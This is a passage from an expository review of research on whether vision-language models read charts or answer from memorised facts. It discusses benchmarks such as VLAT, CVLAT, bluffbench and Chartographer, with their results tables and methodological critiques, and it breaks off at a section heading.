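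3. GPT-4o receives the chart and question without the context, and then the originals. The question passes if both answers are right or both are wrong. If only the answer without context is right, memory did harm. If only the answer with context is right, the context helped. In both of those cases the question fails.

Li and colleagues repeated each question 30 times per condition and compared the accuracies statistically. A pass means that context didn't affect the result. It doesn't show that GPT-4o can read the chart, because a question it always gets wrong also passes. The tree also rejects any question that GPT-4o can answer without the chart, even if it would have read the chart correctly. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a correct answer without the chart doesn't establish how the model uses the chart when it has one.

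The third step is the most useful for detecting override. GPT-4o always correctly named the website with the most visitors in 2010, with or without the treemap, but it found the largest rectangle only 43% of the time when letters replaced the company names. Its perfect score on the original question therefore depended heavily on memory. On a chart of coffee prices, memory lowered the score instead. GPT-4o found the month when coffee was cheapest only 3% of the time, but 93% of the time with the context removed. This was an ordinary VLAT chart, so the model may have learned something false about coffee prices that the true chart contradicted.

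These cases partly cancel out in the average. Li and colleagues also generated a version of VLAT with random data, which makes it possible to compare all four combinations:

| GPT-4o's accuracy with the chart | Context shown | Context removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original VLAT | 57.6% | 55.2% |
| Random data | 44.2% | 62.4% |

Without the context, GPT-4o did slightly better on the random charts, so they were no harder to read. With the context, it did much worse on them. This is good evidence that remembered facts interfered with its reading of the charts, although removing the context also meant rewording the questions, which could have made some of them easier.

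The table also suggests how both earlier studies could have been right. Context made little difference to average accuracy on ordinary charts, which fits what Bendeck and Stasko found for GPT-4V, but it lowered accuracy by 18 points on random charts, as Hong and colleagues would have expected.

It is hard to tell from a model's explanation whether it read a chart or recalled the answer. In a random pie chart, Apple had the smallest share of the smartphone market, but GPT-4o answered that "according to the pie chart" Lenovo had the smallest segment. It answered this question correctly 30% of the time with the companies' names and 100% of the time with letters in their place. Without the chart, it was never right with the names but was right 53% of the time with the letters, so the letters or the new wording may have helped it a little.

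### Diagrams with arrows

Models can also answer questions about the arrows in a diagram from memory instead of reading them. In *Do Vision-Language Models Really Understand Visual Language?*, Hou, Giledereli and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 simple diagrams in which arrows joined random things, such as a gorilla and a clock. The models were good at naming what was in a diagram; GPT-4o identified text labels 99.2% of the time. They were much worse at choosing which pair an arrow connected, averaging 58.9% across nine models.

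When the arrows joined things with related meanings, the average rose to 70.9%, and GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76.6% to 82.8%. The diagrams otherwise followed the same design, so the models were probably using the meanings of the words to guess the connections. Related meanings hardly helped the models count connections (52.6% and 53.3%), perhaps because a model can't infer the number of arrows from knowing that two things are related.

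Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in 1,001 real science diagrams. The models averaged 60.0% on questions such as which creature an arrow connects to fish, and 68.7% on questions that also needed some knowledge, such as which creature eats krill. The second kind should have been harder, but the models evidently did better on it because they could use their knowledge in place of the arrows.

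In another test, GPT-4o received a food web with its original arrows, with no arrows and with random arrows. It answered each time that fish eat krill. This is limited evidence that it ignored the arrows, because the question offered no way to answer that the diagram showed no predator, and "fish" was one of the correct answers for the random arrows. Its count of food chains is stronger evidence, because it answered six for all three versions, although the version with random arrows had four. Both results come from only one diagram and one model.

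### Results from 2026

Lee, Kim and colleagues tested 15 newer models on VLAT and reVLAT, with 120 orderings of the options for each question. One prompt asked for a direct answer, and the other asked the model to describe the chart, extract the values and explain its reasoning. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | VLAT, direct | reVLAT, direct | Change, direct (points) | Change, with explanation (points) |
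|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.73% | 93.29% | −6.44 | −5.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.87% | 88.52% | −6.35 | −4.07 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.09% | 66.19% | −13.90 | −5.88 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.77% | 63.60% | −4.17 | +1.72 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 60.58% | 49.58% | −11.00 | +1.32 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 58.38% | 63.84% | +5.46 | −4.08 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.22% | 38.79% | −14.43 | −2.27 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.89% | 37.66% | −0.23 | −4.18 |

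Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 93.29% on random data, which is strong evidence that it can read these charts, since it could rarely get the right answer from memory. The best models are much better than they were in 2024, when GPT-4V did better than guessing on only 25 of the 53 random questions.

With direct answers, every model except the smaller Gemma 4, with 26 billion parameters, did worse on the random data (14 of 15). When the models explained their answers, the exceptions were Llama 4 Maverick and the larger Gemma 4. No model improved on random data with both prompts, so the gains may be noise. Repeating a question 120 times doesn't make up for having only 53 questions. The smaller Gemma gained 5.46 points, but the spread of scores across questions implies a standard error of about seven points for that gain, if the two tests count as independent samples. Grok 4.20's score dropped very little,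 but it was already close to guessing, so the small drop isn't evidence of robustness.

For some models, changing the prompt affected scores more than changing the data. When asked to explain its answers, GPT-5.5 improved from 80.09% to 93.85% on VLAT and from 66.19% to 87.97% on reVLAT. Lee and colleagues also set the models' built-in reasoning to its lowest level to make the results easier to reproduce, so the scores without explanations probably understate what several of these models can do.

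### Why a lower score on random data is still ambiguous

A model can score lower on reVLAT than on VLAT without overriding anything it reads, so the drop is not a reliable measure of override. If the model uses memory only when it can't read a chart, memory can supply the right answer on VLAT but not on reVLAT.

The formulas at the start of this section fit GPT-5.5's direct scores with more than one set of values. A model would score about 80% and 66% if it read 66% of the charts, knew 41% of the answers and never overrode a chart. It would get the same two scores if it read 75% of the charts, knew 20% of the answers and overrode 12% of the charts it could read. These illustrative figures ignore guessing, but they show that two averages can't determine how often a model overrides a chart.

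The calculation also assumes that random charts are as easy to read as the originals, which may be false. Random values could put two mountains at 6,210 and 6,190 metres, a smaller gap than the one between Everest and K2. New values usually also need new answer options, and Bendeck and Stasko noticed that GPT-4V was sensitive to the options it was given, especially when it had to read off a value.

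Models do misread the random charts. In *Do MLLMs See What We See?*, Duan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,060 answers to reVLAT, with short explanations, from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-VL. They sorted the 309 wrong answers by cause. Some models matched a colour on a map to the wrong interval in the legend, or read a value of 50 as 40. Others read two values correctly and then said the larger was smaller.

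Duan and colleagues suggest that in this last kind of error, an internal rule of thumb may override what the model has read. But their scheme has no category for errors that come from remembered facts, and it depends on what the models wrote. An explanation like GPT-4o's about Lenovo would probably count as a misreading, even if the mistake came from memory.

Some reVLAT questions cannot reveal an override. Ten of the 53 are about the men's heights and weights or the taxi ratings, for which there is no fact to recall. Others are about facts a model is unlikely to know, such as the price of peanuts from room service in Las Vegas. Including these questions in the average makes override look rarer than it is on charts about familiar subjects. CVLAT, which Lee and colleagues built around familiar facts, avoids this problem.

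## Charts that contradict known facts: separating misreading from override

Lee and colleagues built CVLAT, the Counterfactual Visualization Literacy Assessment Test, to measure what a model does when a chart contradicts a fact it probably knows. They kept VLAT's format but replaced its data with data on familiar subjects from economics, political demographics and nature, then altered the numbers. They dropped the questions about clusters and unusual points, because those depend more on spotting patterns than on knowing facts, which left 48 of the original 53 questions.

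### Separate options for reading and recall

Unlike the yes/no questions in HallusionBench, each CVLAT question has separate options for the displayed answer and the recalled answer, plus "Omit" for a model that is unsure. Questions with four or five options also have distractors, which are wrong according to both the chart and real-world facts. For the edited mountain chart, the options might be K2 (displayed), Everest (recalled), Kangchenjunga (a distractor) and "Omit".

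As in the VLAT rerun, every model answers each question with the options in 120 different orders, which gives 5,760 answers per model. The prompt describes the model as an assistant for analysing data visualisations and tells it to reply with only a letter. The prompt doesn't mention that the chart may conflict with known facts.

Lee and colleagues' two checks, against the chart and against the world, sort the answers into four groups:

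| | True in the world | False in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the chart | "Source ambiguity": a correct answer about an ordinary chart | "Visual override": the displayed answer about an edited chart |
| Contradicts the chart | "Factual override": the recalled answer about an edited chart | "Model failure": an answer that fits neither |

An answer labelled a "factual override" can still result from misreading, so CVLAT includes two controls that reuse the same 48 questions. One uses anonymised versions of the edited charts, with neutral labels in place of the names. The other is a question-only test, in which the model is instructed to answer from its knowledge of the world. Hong and colleagues had used similar controls, but with random data.

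### The visual-factual reliance index

Lee and colleagues combine the results into a single number for each question, starting with a correction for guessing. Let S be the share of answers that choose the option of interest, W the share that choose a wrong option and D the number of wrong options. The corrected score is

Score = max(0, S − W/D).

If guesses spread evenly over the options, W/D estimates how much of S is due to chance. On the edited chart with its names, neither the displayed nor the recalled answer counts as wrong, so D = C − 2 for a question with C options. In the two control conditions only one answer is right, so D = C − 1.

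The next step compares each score with what the model can do in the matching control:

- Visualization fidelity: VF = V / (V_anon + ε)
- Factual alignment: FA = F / (F_Q + ε)

V and F are the corrected scores for the displayed and recalled answers about the edited chart. V_anon is the corrected score for reading the anonymised chart, and F_Q is the corrected score on the question-only test. The constant ε is one millionth and prevents division by zero. The visual-factual reliance index is then

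VFRI = (VF − FA) / (VF + FA + ε).

The index runs from −1, when the model gives only the recalled answer, to +1, when it gives only the displayed one. A model's overall index is its average over the 48 questions.

Here is an example with invented numbers, for a question with five options about which mountain is tallest:

| Condition and answer (invented figures) | Chose it | Chose a wrong option | Corrected score |
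|---|---|---|---|
| Edited chart, "K2" | 50% | 15% | 50 − 15/3 = 45% |
| Edited chart, "Everest" | 35% | 15% | 35 − 15/3 = 30% |
| Anonymised chart, tallest bar | 84% | 16% | 84 − 16/4 = 80% |
| No chart, "Everest" | 92% | 8% | 92 − 8/4 = 90% |

Visualization fidelity is 0.45/0.80 ≈ 0.56, and factual alignment is 0.30/0.90 ≈ 0.33. The index is (0.56 − 0.33)/(0.56 + 0.33) ≈ +0.26, so the model favors the chart over the known fact on this question.

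### Results for 15 models

The models date from April 2026 or earlier. The two control columns below show how often each model read the anonymised chart correctly and how often it recalled the fact. The next three columns break down its answers about the edited chart with names included.

| Model | Anonymised chart | Question only | Displayed | Recalled | Neither | Index (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
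| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | 88.9% | 90.8% | 6.1% | 3.1% | +0.892 (+0.77 to +0.98) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 83.2% | 79.4% | 13.7% | 6.9% | +0.669 (+0.44 to +0.87) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.4% | 80.9% | 50.1% | 36.7% | 13.2% | +0.325 (+0.04 to +0.59) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.1% | 84.8% | 63.5% | 30.8% | 5.6% | +0.310 (+0.05 to +0.56) |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.3% | 84.7% | 49.0% | 38.3% | 12.7% | +0.247 (−0.01 to +0.50) |
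| Gemma 4 26B | 82.5% | 77.5% | 56.3% | 31.4% | 12.3% | +0.208 (−0.07 to +0.47) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.9% | 73.8% | 46.0% | 38.2% | 15.9% | +0.172 (−0.11 to +0.45) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.0% | 74.7% | 49.2% | 43.4% | 7.4% | +0.120 (−0.15 to +0.39) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.2% | 62.7% | 32.6% | 47.2% | 20.2% | +0.048 (−0.27 to +0.36) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 84.8% | 33.3% | 54.2% | 12.6% | −0.106 (−0.37 to +0.15) |
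| Grok 4.3 | 33.7% | 63.7% | 17.2% | 59.8% | 23.1% | −0.293 (−0.48 to −0.10) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 60.7% | 76.7% | 25.3% | 55.1% | 19.7% | −0.339 (−0.52 to −0.15) |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 59.6% | 62.9% | 27.6% | 53.9% | 18.6% | −0.358 (−0.61 to −0.10) |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73.1% | 62.8% | 38.1% | 50.7% | 11.2% | −0.496 (−0.72 to −0.25) |
| Grok 4.20 | 35.8% | 57.6% | 17.5% | 57.8% | 24.8% | −0.594 (−0.78 to −0.37) |

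The models ranged very widely, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which almost always followed the chart, to Grok 4.20, which gave the recalled answer more than three times as often as the displayed one. Lee and colleagues call the nine models with a positive index "visualization-oriented" and the other six "factual knowledge-oriented". But the intervals for six of the 15 models (GPT-5.5, both Gemmas, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-VL-8B and Llama 4 Maverick) include zero, so the test can't establish which way they lean. Qwen3-VL-8B is classed as "visualization-oriented" even though it gave the recalled answer more often than the displayed one.

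### Misreading still affects the index

Dividing by the reading score only partly stops poor vision from looking like a preference for known facts. For example, two models that know every fact can get the same index for different reasons. Model A can read 60% of the charts and always follows those, but answers from memory about the rest. Model B can read all the charts but answers from memory about 40% of them. Both models have an index of +1 on 60% of the questions and −1 on the other 40%, for an average of +0.2. The division doesn't separate them because Model A's displayed score is zero on the charts it can't read, and zero divided by a low reading score is still zero.

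The anonymised charts distinguish the two models. Without names to prompt its memory, Model B reads every chart correctly, while Model A reads 60% correctly and guesses some of the others correctly. For real models, it is therefore useful to compare how often they give the displayed answer with and without the names, since poor vision alone can't explain a large difference.

All 15 models gave the displayed answer less often when the names were present. The drop was only 3.5 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was largest for Llama 4 Maverick, at 38.8 points, although Maverick's index is close to zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped 33.8 points despite its positive index.

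Lucky guesses on the anonymised charts account for some of these drops. Suppose a model guesses whenever it can't read an anonymised chart, and a third of those guesses are right. Haiku could then read about 74% of the charts, but it gave the displayed answer only 49% of the time when they had names. The 25-point gap is probably override. The same rough calculation gives gaps of about 21 points for Qwen3-VL-32B, 14 for GPT-5.5, 8 for Claude Opus 4.7 and less than 1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

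For Qwen3-VL-8B and the two Groks, there is no gap left to explain. The Groks scored at about chance on the anonymised charts, so they may have often answered from memory only because they could get little information from the charts. The answer format seems partly responsible for their low scores, since Grok 4.20's VLAT score roughly doubled when it had to describe the chart and explain its reasoning.

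Models can also fall back on other text in the prompt. In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) gave models a chart and a written report that supported different answers, then made one of them harder to read. Blurring the chart moved the models toward the report more than corrupting the report's text moved them toward the chart. This held for the six open models in the main experiment and for GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The experiment doesn't measure recall, because the report was in the prompt, but it suggests that models follow a chart more readily when they can read it well.

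Weak reading also inflates the fidelity score. Grok 4.3 gave the displayed answer only 17.2% of the time but has a visualization fidelity of 1.070. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the displayed answer 90.8% of the time and has a lower fidelity, 0.987. Lee and colleagues note that the low-scoring Grok models exceed 1 because the ratio has no upper limit.

The correction for guessing adds to the problem. Take a question whose only options are the displayed answer, the recalled answer and "Omit", and a model that tosses a coin between the first two:

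1. About the edited chart, it gives the displayed answer half the time. Neither of its answers counts as wrong, so its corrected score is 0.5.
2. About the anonymised chart, it is right half the time and wrong half the time. With two wrong options, its corrected score is 0.5 − 0.5/2, or 0.25.
3. Its visualization fidelity is 0.5/0.25, or 2.

A model that reads perfectly and always follows the chart scores 1. A model that answers by coin toss also has a factual alignment of 2, so its index is 0, which is reasonable. But for a model that guesses a lot, neither fidelity nor alignment means much on its own.

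Three-option questions also have the same weakness as yes/no questions. They have no distractors, so a model that misreads the chart and doesn't choose "Omit" has to give the recalled answer. The published shares pool these questions with the four- and five-option ones, which better separate misreading from recall.

### Do larger models follow charts less?

The three Qwen3-VL models scored almost the same on the question-only test, between 62.7% and 62.9%, but their indexes were very different: +0.048 for the 8-billion-parameter model, −0.496 for the 32-billion and −0.358 for the 235-billion. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models had similar access to the facts but differed in how strongly they favoured those facts over the chart.

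The 32-billion-parameter model gave the displayed answer more often than the smallest model did (38.1% against 32.6%). Its index is lower because it read far more of the anonymised charts correctly (73.1% against 46.2%), so it fell further short of its own reading accuracy. This is good evidence of override in the 32-billion model, but weak evidence that the smallest model follows charts more closely, since that model read fewer than half of the anonymised charts correctly.

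Lee and colleagues also ran the two smaller models in a compressed 4-bit form but used an online service for the largest. Equal averages on the question-only test don't show that the models answered the same questions correctly or with equal confidence. A model that gives "Everest" a slightly higher probability than "K2" and one that gives "Everest" a probability near 1 can both answer "Everest" every time.

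Other model families don't show the same pattern. Llama 4 Maverick favoured recalled answers less than Llama 4 Scout, though it is several times larger. Cheng, Nguyen and Mastropaolo (2026), in *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation*, found that the effect of size depended on how difficult the material was. They used the kind of diagram that software engineers draw to plan programs, in which an arrow from "Dog" to "Animal" means that a dog is a type of animal. They reversed the arrows and told the models to rely only on the diagram.

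Accuracy in the Qwen3 family on two-box diagrams with a reversed arrow rose steadily with model size, from 21.7% at 2 billion parameters to 80.3% at 32 billion. But on three-box diagrams with every arrow reversed, the 32-billion model scored only 32.2%, below the 8-billion model's 44.0%. GPT-5.4 scored about the same on normal and reversed two-box diagrams (90.7% and 91.1%) and fell to 86.1% with three boxes.

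Cheng and colleagues also tested a version with initials in place of names, which serves the same purpose as CVLAT's anonymised charts. They used it to decide which models' mistakes counted as evidence of bias. With initials, the 4-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 got the arrow's direction right only 12.4% of the time, so its low score on reversed arrows doesn't show that it was following the names. Excluding models that read poorly is safer than dividing by their scores. Here it made little difference to the average, since reversing the arrow lowered accuracy by 32.9 points among the four open models that passed the reading checks and by 33.5 among all eight.

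Whether a larger model is better at following what it sees in an edited picture depends on the subject. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL's accuracy on whether an object was present rose from 31.9% with the 8-billion-parameter model to 74.4% with the 32-billion-parameter one. On fashion pictures, accuracy fell from 32.5% to 27.3%.

### How people answered the same questions

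Lee and colleagues gave the 48 questions to 30 people in the United States without telling them that the charts were false. Participants gave the displayed answer 60.76% of the time and the recalled answer 13.26% of the time. Each participant gave the displayed answer more often than the recalled one, with individual indexes from +0.12 to +0.94 and a mean of +0.64.

Only Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the displayed answer more often than people did. Sonnet gave it 63.5% of the time, slightly more often than people, but it gave the recalled answer 30.8% of the time, more than twice as often as people did. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the recalled answer less often than people, while Opus gave it about as often.

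People and models also made different kinds of mistakes. When people didn't give the displayed answer, they gave the recalled one about a third of the time, and otherwise chose a distractor or gave no answer. The models gave the recalled answer in 66% to 85% of their mistakes. Even the two best models, which made few mistakes, mostly gave the recalled answer when they were wrong.

The 30 people didn't take either control test, so some of them may have followed the chart because they didn't know the fact. For example, one chart shows the quarterly revenue of technology companies, and a person who doesn't know whether IBM earned more than Facebook can't use that knowledge to override the chart. The human indexes also aren't divided by control scores, so their mean of +0.64 isn't comparable with the +0.669 for Opus.

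Lee and colleagues point out that people chose the recalled answer less often than chance would predict. This rules out random guessing, but it doesn't show that the participants knew the facts and set them aside, because anyone who reads charts reasonably well will choose the recalled answer less often than a guesser would.

### Settings and coverage

The models again ran with their built-in reasoning at its lowest level, which differed between models. It was "low" for Gemini 3.1 Pro, "minimal" for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and off for the Claude models, GPT-5.5 and the Groks. This difference may partly explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Claude Opus 4.7. The table shows results with little or no reasoning, but people who use these models for data analysis will often have reasoning switched on.

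The intervals are so wide because the 86,400 answers come from only 48 questions. That is also too few questions to compare types of chart or task with any confidence.

All the edits change numbers and leave colours, layout and the order of events unchanged. Lee and colleagues also didn't systematically vary how far the edited numbers were from the true ones, although a model might reasonably treat a believable value differently from an absurd one.

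The wording is ambiguous, as it was in HallusionBench's population question. "Which planet has the larger diameter?" doesn't mention the chart, so some recalled answers may come from treating it as a question about the real planets. However, the prompt says the task is to analyse visualisations, and the human participants evidently took the questions to be about the charts.

### Tests of newer models

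The best evidence on models released since then comes from bluffbench, a test by the data-science software company Posit. Couch and Altman (2025), in *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see*, secretly altered 11 well-known datasets and asked models to plot them and describe the result. In *mtcars*, a table of car specifications that comes with the programming language R, they reversed the horsepower figures so that more powerful cars appeared to use less fuel. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all described the usual relationship, in which more powerful cars use more fuel.

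Altman and Couch (2026), in *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere*, tested whether poor vision explained the models' errors on the altered plots. On plots with generic labels such as "x" and "y", Claude Opus 4.5 was right 92% of the time and GPT-5.2 was right every time. These plots showed different data from the altered ones, so they are a weaker control than CVLAT's anonymised charts. But a separate copy of the model, which saw only the altered plot and was told to ignore the labels, also described it fairly accurately. These results make override much more likely than misreading.

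Scores on the altered datasets have risen quickly. Posit (2026) reported in June that the best score had risen from 12% (Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025) to 33% (GPT-5.2, December 2025), 67% (Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026) and 73% (Claude Fable 5, June 2026). These figures are rough because they come from 11 datasets with three attempts at each, but the trend is too large to be noise. Fable 5 may be better than its score suggests, because in nearly all its failures a biology safeguard had passed the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

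The models could have learned about bluffbench itself, since its questions and several articles about it were online, but a follow-up makes that less likely to be the whole explanation. Posit's July newsletter describes an attempt to build a harder version with longer, more realistic conversations, in which the same kind of trick mostly failed to fool the models. The developers also let models alter the data, then secretly restored the original pattern in the plot. The models reliably noticed that their change seemed to have had no effect.

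Posit therefore built bluffbench2 around small faults that real data might contain, such as a few points that lie exactly on a fitted line because someone filled in missing values. The best models, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 16%. When the developers made the faults slightly more obvious, models consistently mentioned them, which suggests the models had failed to see the fainter ones.

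Misreading is still common on difficult charts. *Chartography* (2026) tests models on specialised graphics such as survival curves and contour maps. On one diagram of flows between sectors, every model found the largest flow into a sector and missed the three thinner ones beside it. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page lists Chartography scores of 71.6% for Gemini 4 Argon, 71% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.3% for Claude Opus 5.5.

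Recall causes some errors on ordinary charts. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) sorts the base model's failures on 24 chart questions by cause. In ten cases the answer depended on a difference too fine to judge by eye, and in seven the model found the right marks but misinterpreted them, such as by inverting a colour key. In six it relied on printed labels or outside knowledge instead of the marks, and in one it misread the question. Recall can therefore explain at most a quarter of these failures.

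## Familiar charts redrawn with new data

The edited charts so far mostly contradict facts that many people know, such as which mountain is the tallest. A model might also remember one particular chart, because it may have trained on a benchmark whose figures, questions and answers are all online. One benchmark question is how many bars exceed 0.25 in the "Tax Decrease" panel of an economics figure, and hardly anyone knows the answer. Redrawing that figure with new data contradicts what the model may have seen in training without contradicting any well-known fact.

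*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which covers 20 benchmarks, reports that some base models (models not yet trained to be assistants) can reproduce whole test questions with their reference answers. The evidence that models memorise chart benchmarks is less direct. *ChartAgent* (2025) describes cases from two public chart benchmarks in which OpenAI's o3 misidentified parts of a chart but still gave the right answer, or gave decimals that a person could hardly have read off the image.

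### How Chartographer makes new versions of a chart

Chartographer, a method released in May 2026, turns a published chart question into a family of similar ones:

1. GPT-5.2 reconstructs the chart as a data file, which holds the names and values, and a Python program that draws the chart from the file.
2. Automatic checks compare the redrawn chart with the original. If they find a mismatch, the model revises its work, for up to five rounds.
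3. Human reviewers check the labels, scales, legend and values, and whether the question still has a clear answer. They fix problems that the automatic revisions could not, or reject the chart.
4. GPT-5.2 writes a program that generates new data in the same format. Running it ten times with different random seeds gives ten variants of the chart. The program has to change things like rankings or trends, since small random shifts might leave every answer as it was.
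5. Another program calculates the right answer for each variant from its data. The question nearly always keeps its original wording.

Programs rather than people compute the 4,400 answers, although a mistake in one program could affect a whole family. The models under test receive only a chart and a question, with an instruction to answer "using the chart image", which avoids the ambiguous wording of some HallusionBench and CVLAT questions.

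The 440 questions come from three benchmarks. ChartQA supplies 150, and CharXiv (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2024), which is built from figures in scientific papers, supplies 148. The answers to the part of CharXiv that Chartographer uses are public. The other 142 questions come from *ChartMuseum* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which uses real charts from 184 websites. People answer 93% of ChartMuseum's questions correctly. Chartographer started with 335 charts and dropped 14, mostly flow diagrams and other unusual designs that its programs could not reproduce, so the results don't cover the most elaborate graphics.

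### Redrawing a chart without changing its data

A model might fail on a variant because of a new font or colour rather than the new data. To check this, the developers also tested every model on the reconstructions from step 3, which keep the original data. The 15 models averaged 45.0% on the original ChartMuseum charts and 44.9% on the reconstructions. The developers inspected all 142 ChartMuseum questions and judged 138 of them about as difficult on the reconstruction as on the original.

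Average accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change. The 15 models together gave 959 correct answers to ChartMuseum questions when shown the original charts. In 215 of these cases (22%), the same model answered incorrectly when shown a reconstruction with the same data. A similar number of answers changed from wrong to right.

Some of these changes are probably due to luck. The questions a model answered correctly on the original charts include some lucky guesses, and the model may well guess wrongly on the redrawn charts. A test that uses only those questions will therefore find some failures on them, even if the model has memorised nothing.

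### Measuring what happens when the data change

Chartographer's simplest measure compares a model's accuracy on the variants, V, with its accuracy on the originals, O:

relative change = (V − O) / O.

This can be misleading, because a model may fail on the variants of one question and improve on those of another. The developers therefore also calculate conditional variant accuracy, which counts only the variants of questions that the model answered correctly on the original chart. They sort the answers to those variants into three groups:

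- A correct update is a right answer about the variant.
- A stale prediction repeats the answer given for the original chart, which is now wrong.
- A noisy update is a different answer that is also wrong.

Here is an invented family. A bar chart shows the number of visitors to four museums in a small town, and the question is which had the most. On the original chart, the model correctly answers "Railway". It then answers the same question about ten variants:

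| Number of variants | Right answer | Model's answer | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Railway | Railway | Correct update |
| 4 | Another museum | That museum | Correct update |
| 3 | Another museum | Railway | Stale prediction |
| 1 | Another museum | A third museum | Noisy update |

The model makes 60% correct updates, 30% stale predictions and 10% noisy updates. Two of the six "correct updates" required no change of answer, so a model that always answered "Railway", whatever the chart showed, would still be right 20% of the time. reVLAT avoided this by making every randomised answer differ from the published one.

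Suppose there is a second family, in which the model gets the original wrong but seven of the ten variants right. Its accuracy across both families is then 50% on the originals and 65% on the variants (13 of 20), a relative change of +30%. Its conditional variant accuracy is still 60%, because that measure excludes families where the model gets the original wrong.

### Results for the three benchmarks

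The developers tested nine proprietary models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and six smaller open ones. On average, accuracy fell by 4.3% on ChartQA and 18.2% on ChartMuseum in relative terms. GPT-5.4 dropped from 70.4% on the original ChartMuseum charts to 55.4% on the variants, a relative loss of about a fifth.

On CharXiv, the models' average accuracy was 1.1% higher on the charts with new data than on the originals. Image quality affects this comparison, because many of the originals are low-resolution and the new charts are sharp. Redrawing the originals with their old data raised accuracy from 49.6% to 54.0%. Compared with these redrawn originals, the new data lowered accuracy by 6.1%.

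The next table covers only the questions that each model got right on the original chart.

| Benchmark and models | Correct updates | Noisy updates | Stale predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA, proprietary | 92.9% | 6.6% | 0.5% |
| ChartQA, open | 85.1% | 12.5% | 2.3% |
| CharXiv, proprietary | 72.6% | 21.4% | 6.0% |
| CharXiv, open | 47.3% | 37.8% | 14.9% |
| ChartMuseum, proprietary | 57.9% | 32.7% | 9.4% |
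| ChartMuseum, open | 41.0% | 43.2% | 15.8% |

These failure rates look alarming, but the reconstructions show that part of them has nothing to do with new data. After success on the original, all 15 models together had these results:

| Benchmark | Right on the reconstruction | Right on the variants |
|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 95% | 90% |
| CharXiv | 83% | 63% |
| ChartMuseum | 78% | 51% |

On each benchmark, models fail on the reconstructions a little under half as often as on the variants. The comparison is rough, because the first column pools all the answers while the second averages the models' scores. But it suggests that nearly half of the failures on variants could have happened without any change to the data. The remaining failures are still a large effect on CharXiv and ChartMuseum.

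Repeated runs also suggest that chance affects the results. The developers ran five GPT models on ChartMuseum two more times. In the first run, 321 cases involved a model getting the original right and at least one of its ten variants wrong, and 216 of these (67%) recurred in both later runs. A model can easily get at least one of ten variants wrong, so most of the other cases probably disappeared because the model missed the original in a later run.

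The losses on ChartQA are probably small because much of the information in its charts is printed as text. Tang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet transcribe the text on each chart without seeing the question, then answer from the transcript alone. It scored 74.1% on ChartQA, compared with 87.4% when it could see the charts. On ChartMuseum, its score fell from 61.3% with the charts to 15.2% with the transcripts alone.

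Chartographer's results fit this explanation. Proprietary models had a conditional variant accuracy of 78.7% on ChartMuseum questions that depend on printed text, but only 46.0% on questions that depend on lengths, positions and other visual features. One of the text questions is about the number of seats held by political parties. The new data changed the answer from 47 to 72, and all the models in the developers' example gave the new answer.

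### The "Time Wasters" chart

The most suggestive stale prediction involves a ChartMuseum chart in which coloured bands show when, between childhood and age 32, a person took part in various activities. The question is which of the red "Time Wasters" lasted longest, and on the original chart the answer is watching television. On the chart redrawn with new data, a different activity lasted longest, but GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all still answered "Watching TV".

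Their explanations also changed little. GPT-5.4 wrote almost the same sentence both times, saying that television began in early childhood, continued into adulthood and outlasted video games and concerts. This would be expected if the models were recalling the original chart.

There are at least two other explanations. The models may have missed the difference, because the bands have irregular shapes and no marked endpoints, and the variant looks much like the original. They may also have relied on general knowledge, since most people do start watching television before they play video games or go to concerts. The error would then be ordinary recall, like answering "Everest", and could occur even if the models had never seen the chart before. Replacing the activities' names with neutral labels would help to test this second explanation.

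The developers looked for the same pattern across ChartMuseum. They took all 252 stale predictions from these three models and an equal number of noisy updates, and compared each explanation with the one the model had given for the original chart. GPT-4.1 mini rated from 0 to 100 how much the second explanation reused factual claims from the first, without being told whether the prediction was stale or a noisy update.

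| Model | Stale predictions | Noisy updates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 89.1 | 59.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.8 | 57.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.6 | 65.7 |

The difference is large, but some of it would appear even without memorisation. A stale prediction repeats the earlier answer, and two explanations for the same answer are likely to share claims, whereas the explanation for a noisy update supports a different answer. A fairer comparison would use variants on which the old answer was still right, because both explanations would again support the same answer. If stale predictions reused more claims than correct answers on those variants did, the case for memorisation would be stronger. The developers say that their comparison can't distinguish memorisation from misreading or chance.

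### Why a repeated answer is weak evidence of memorisation

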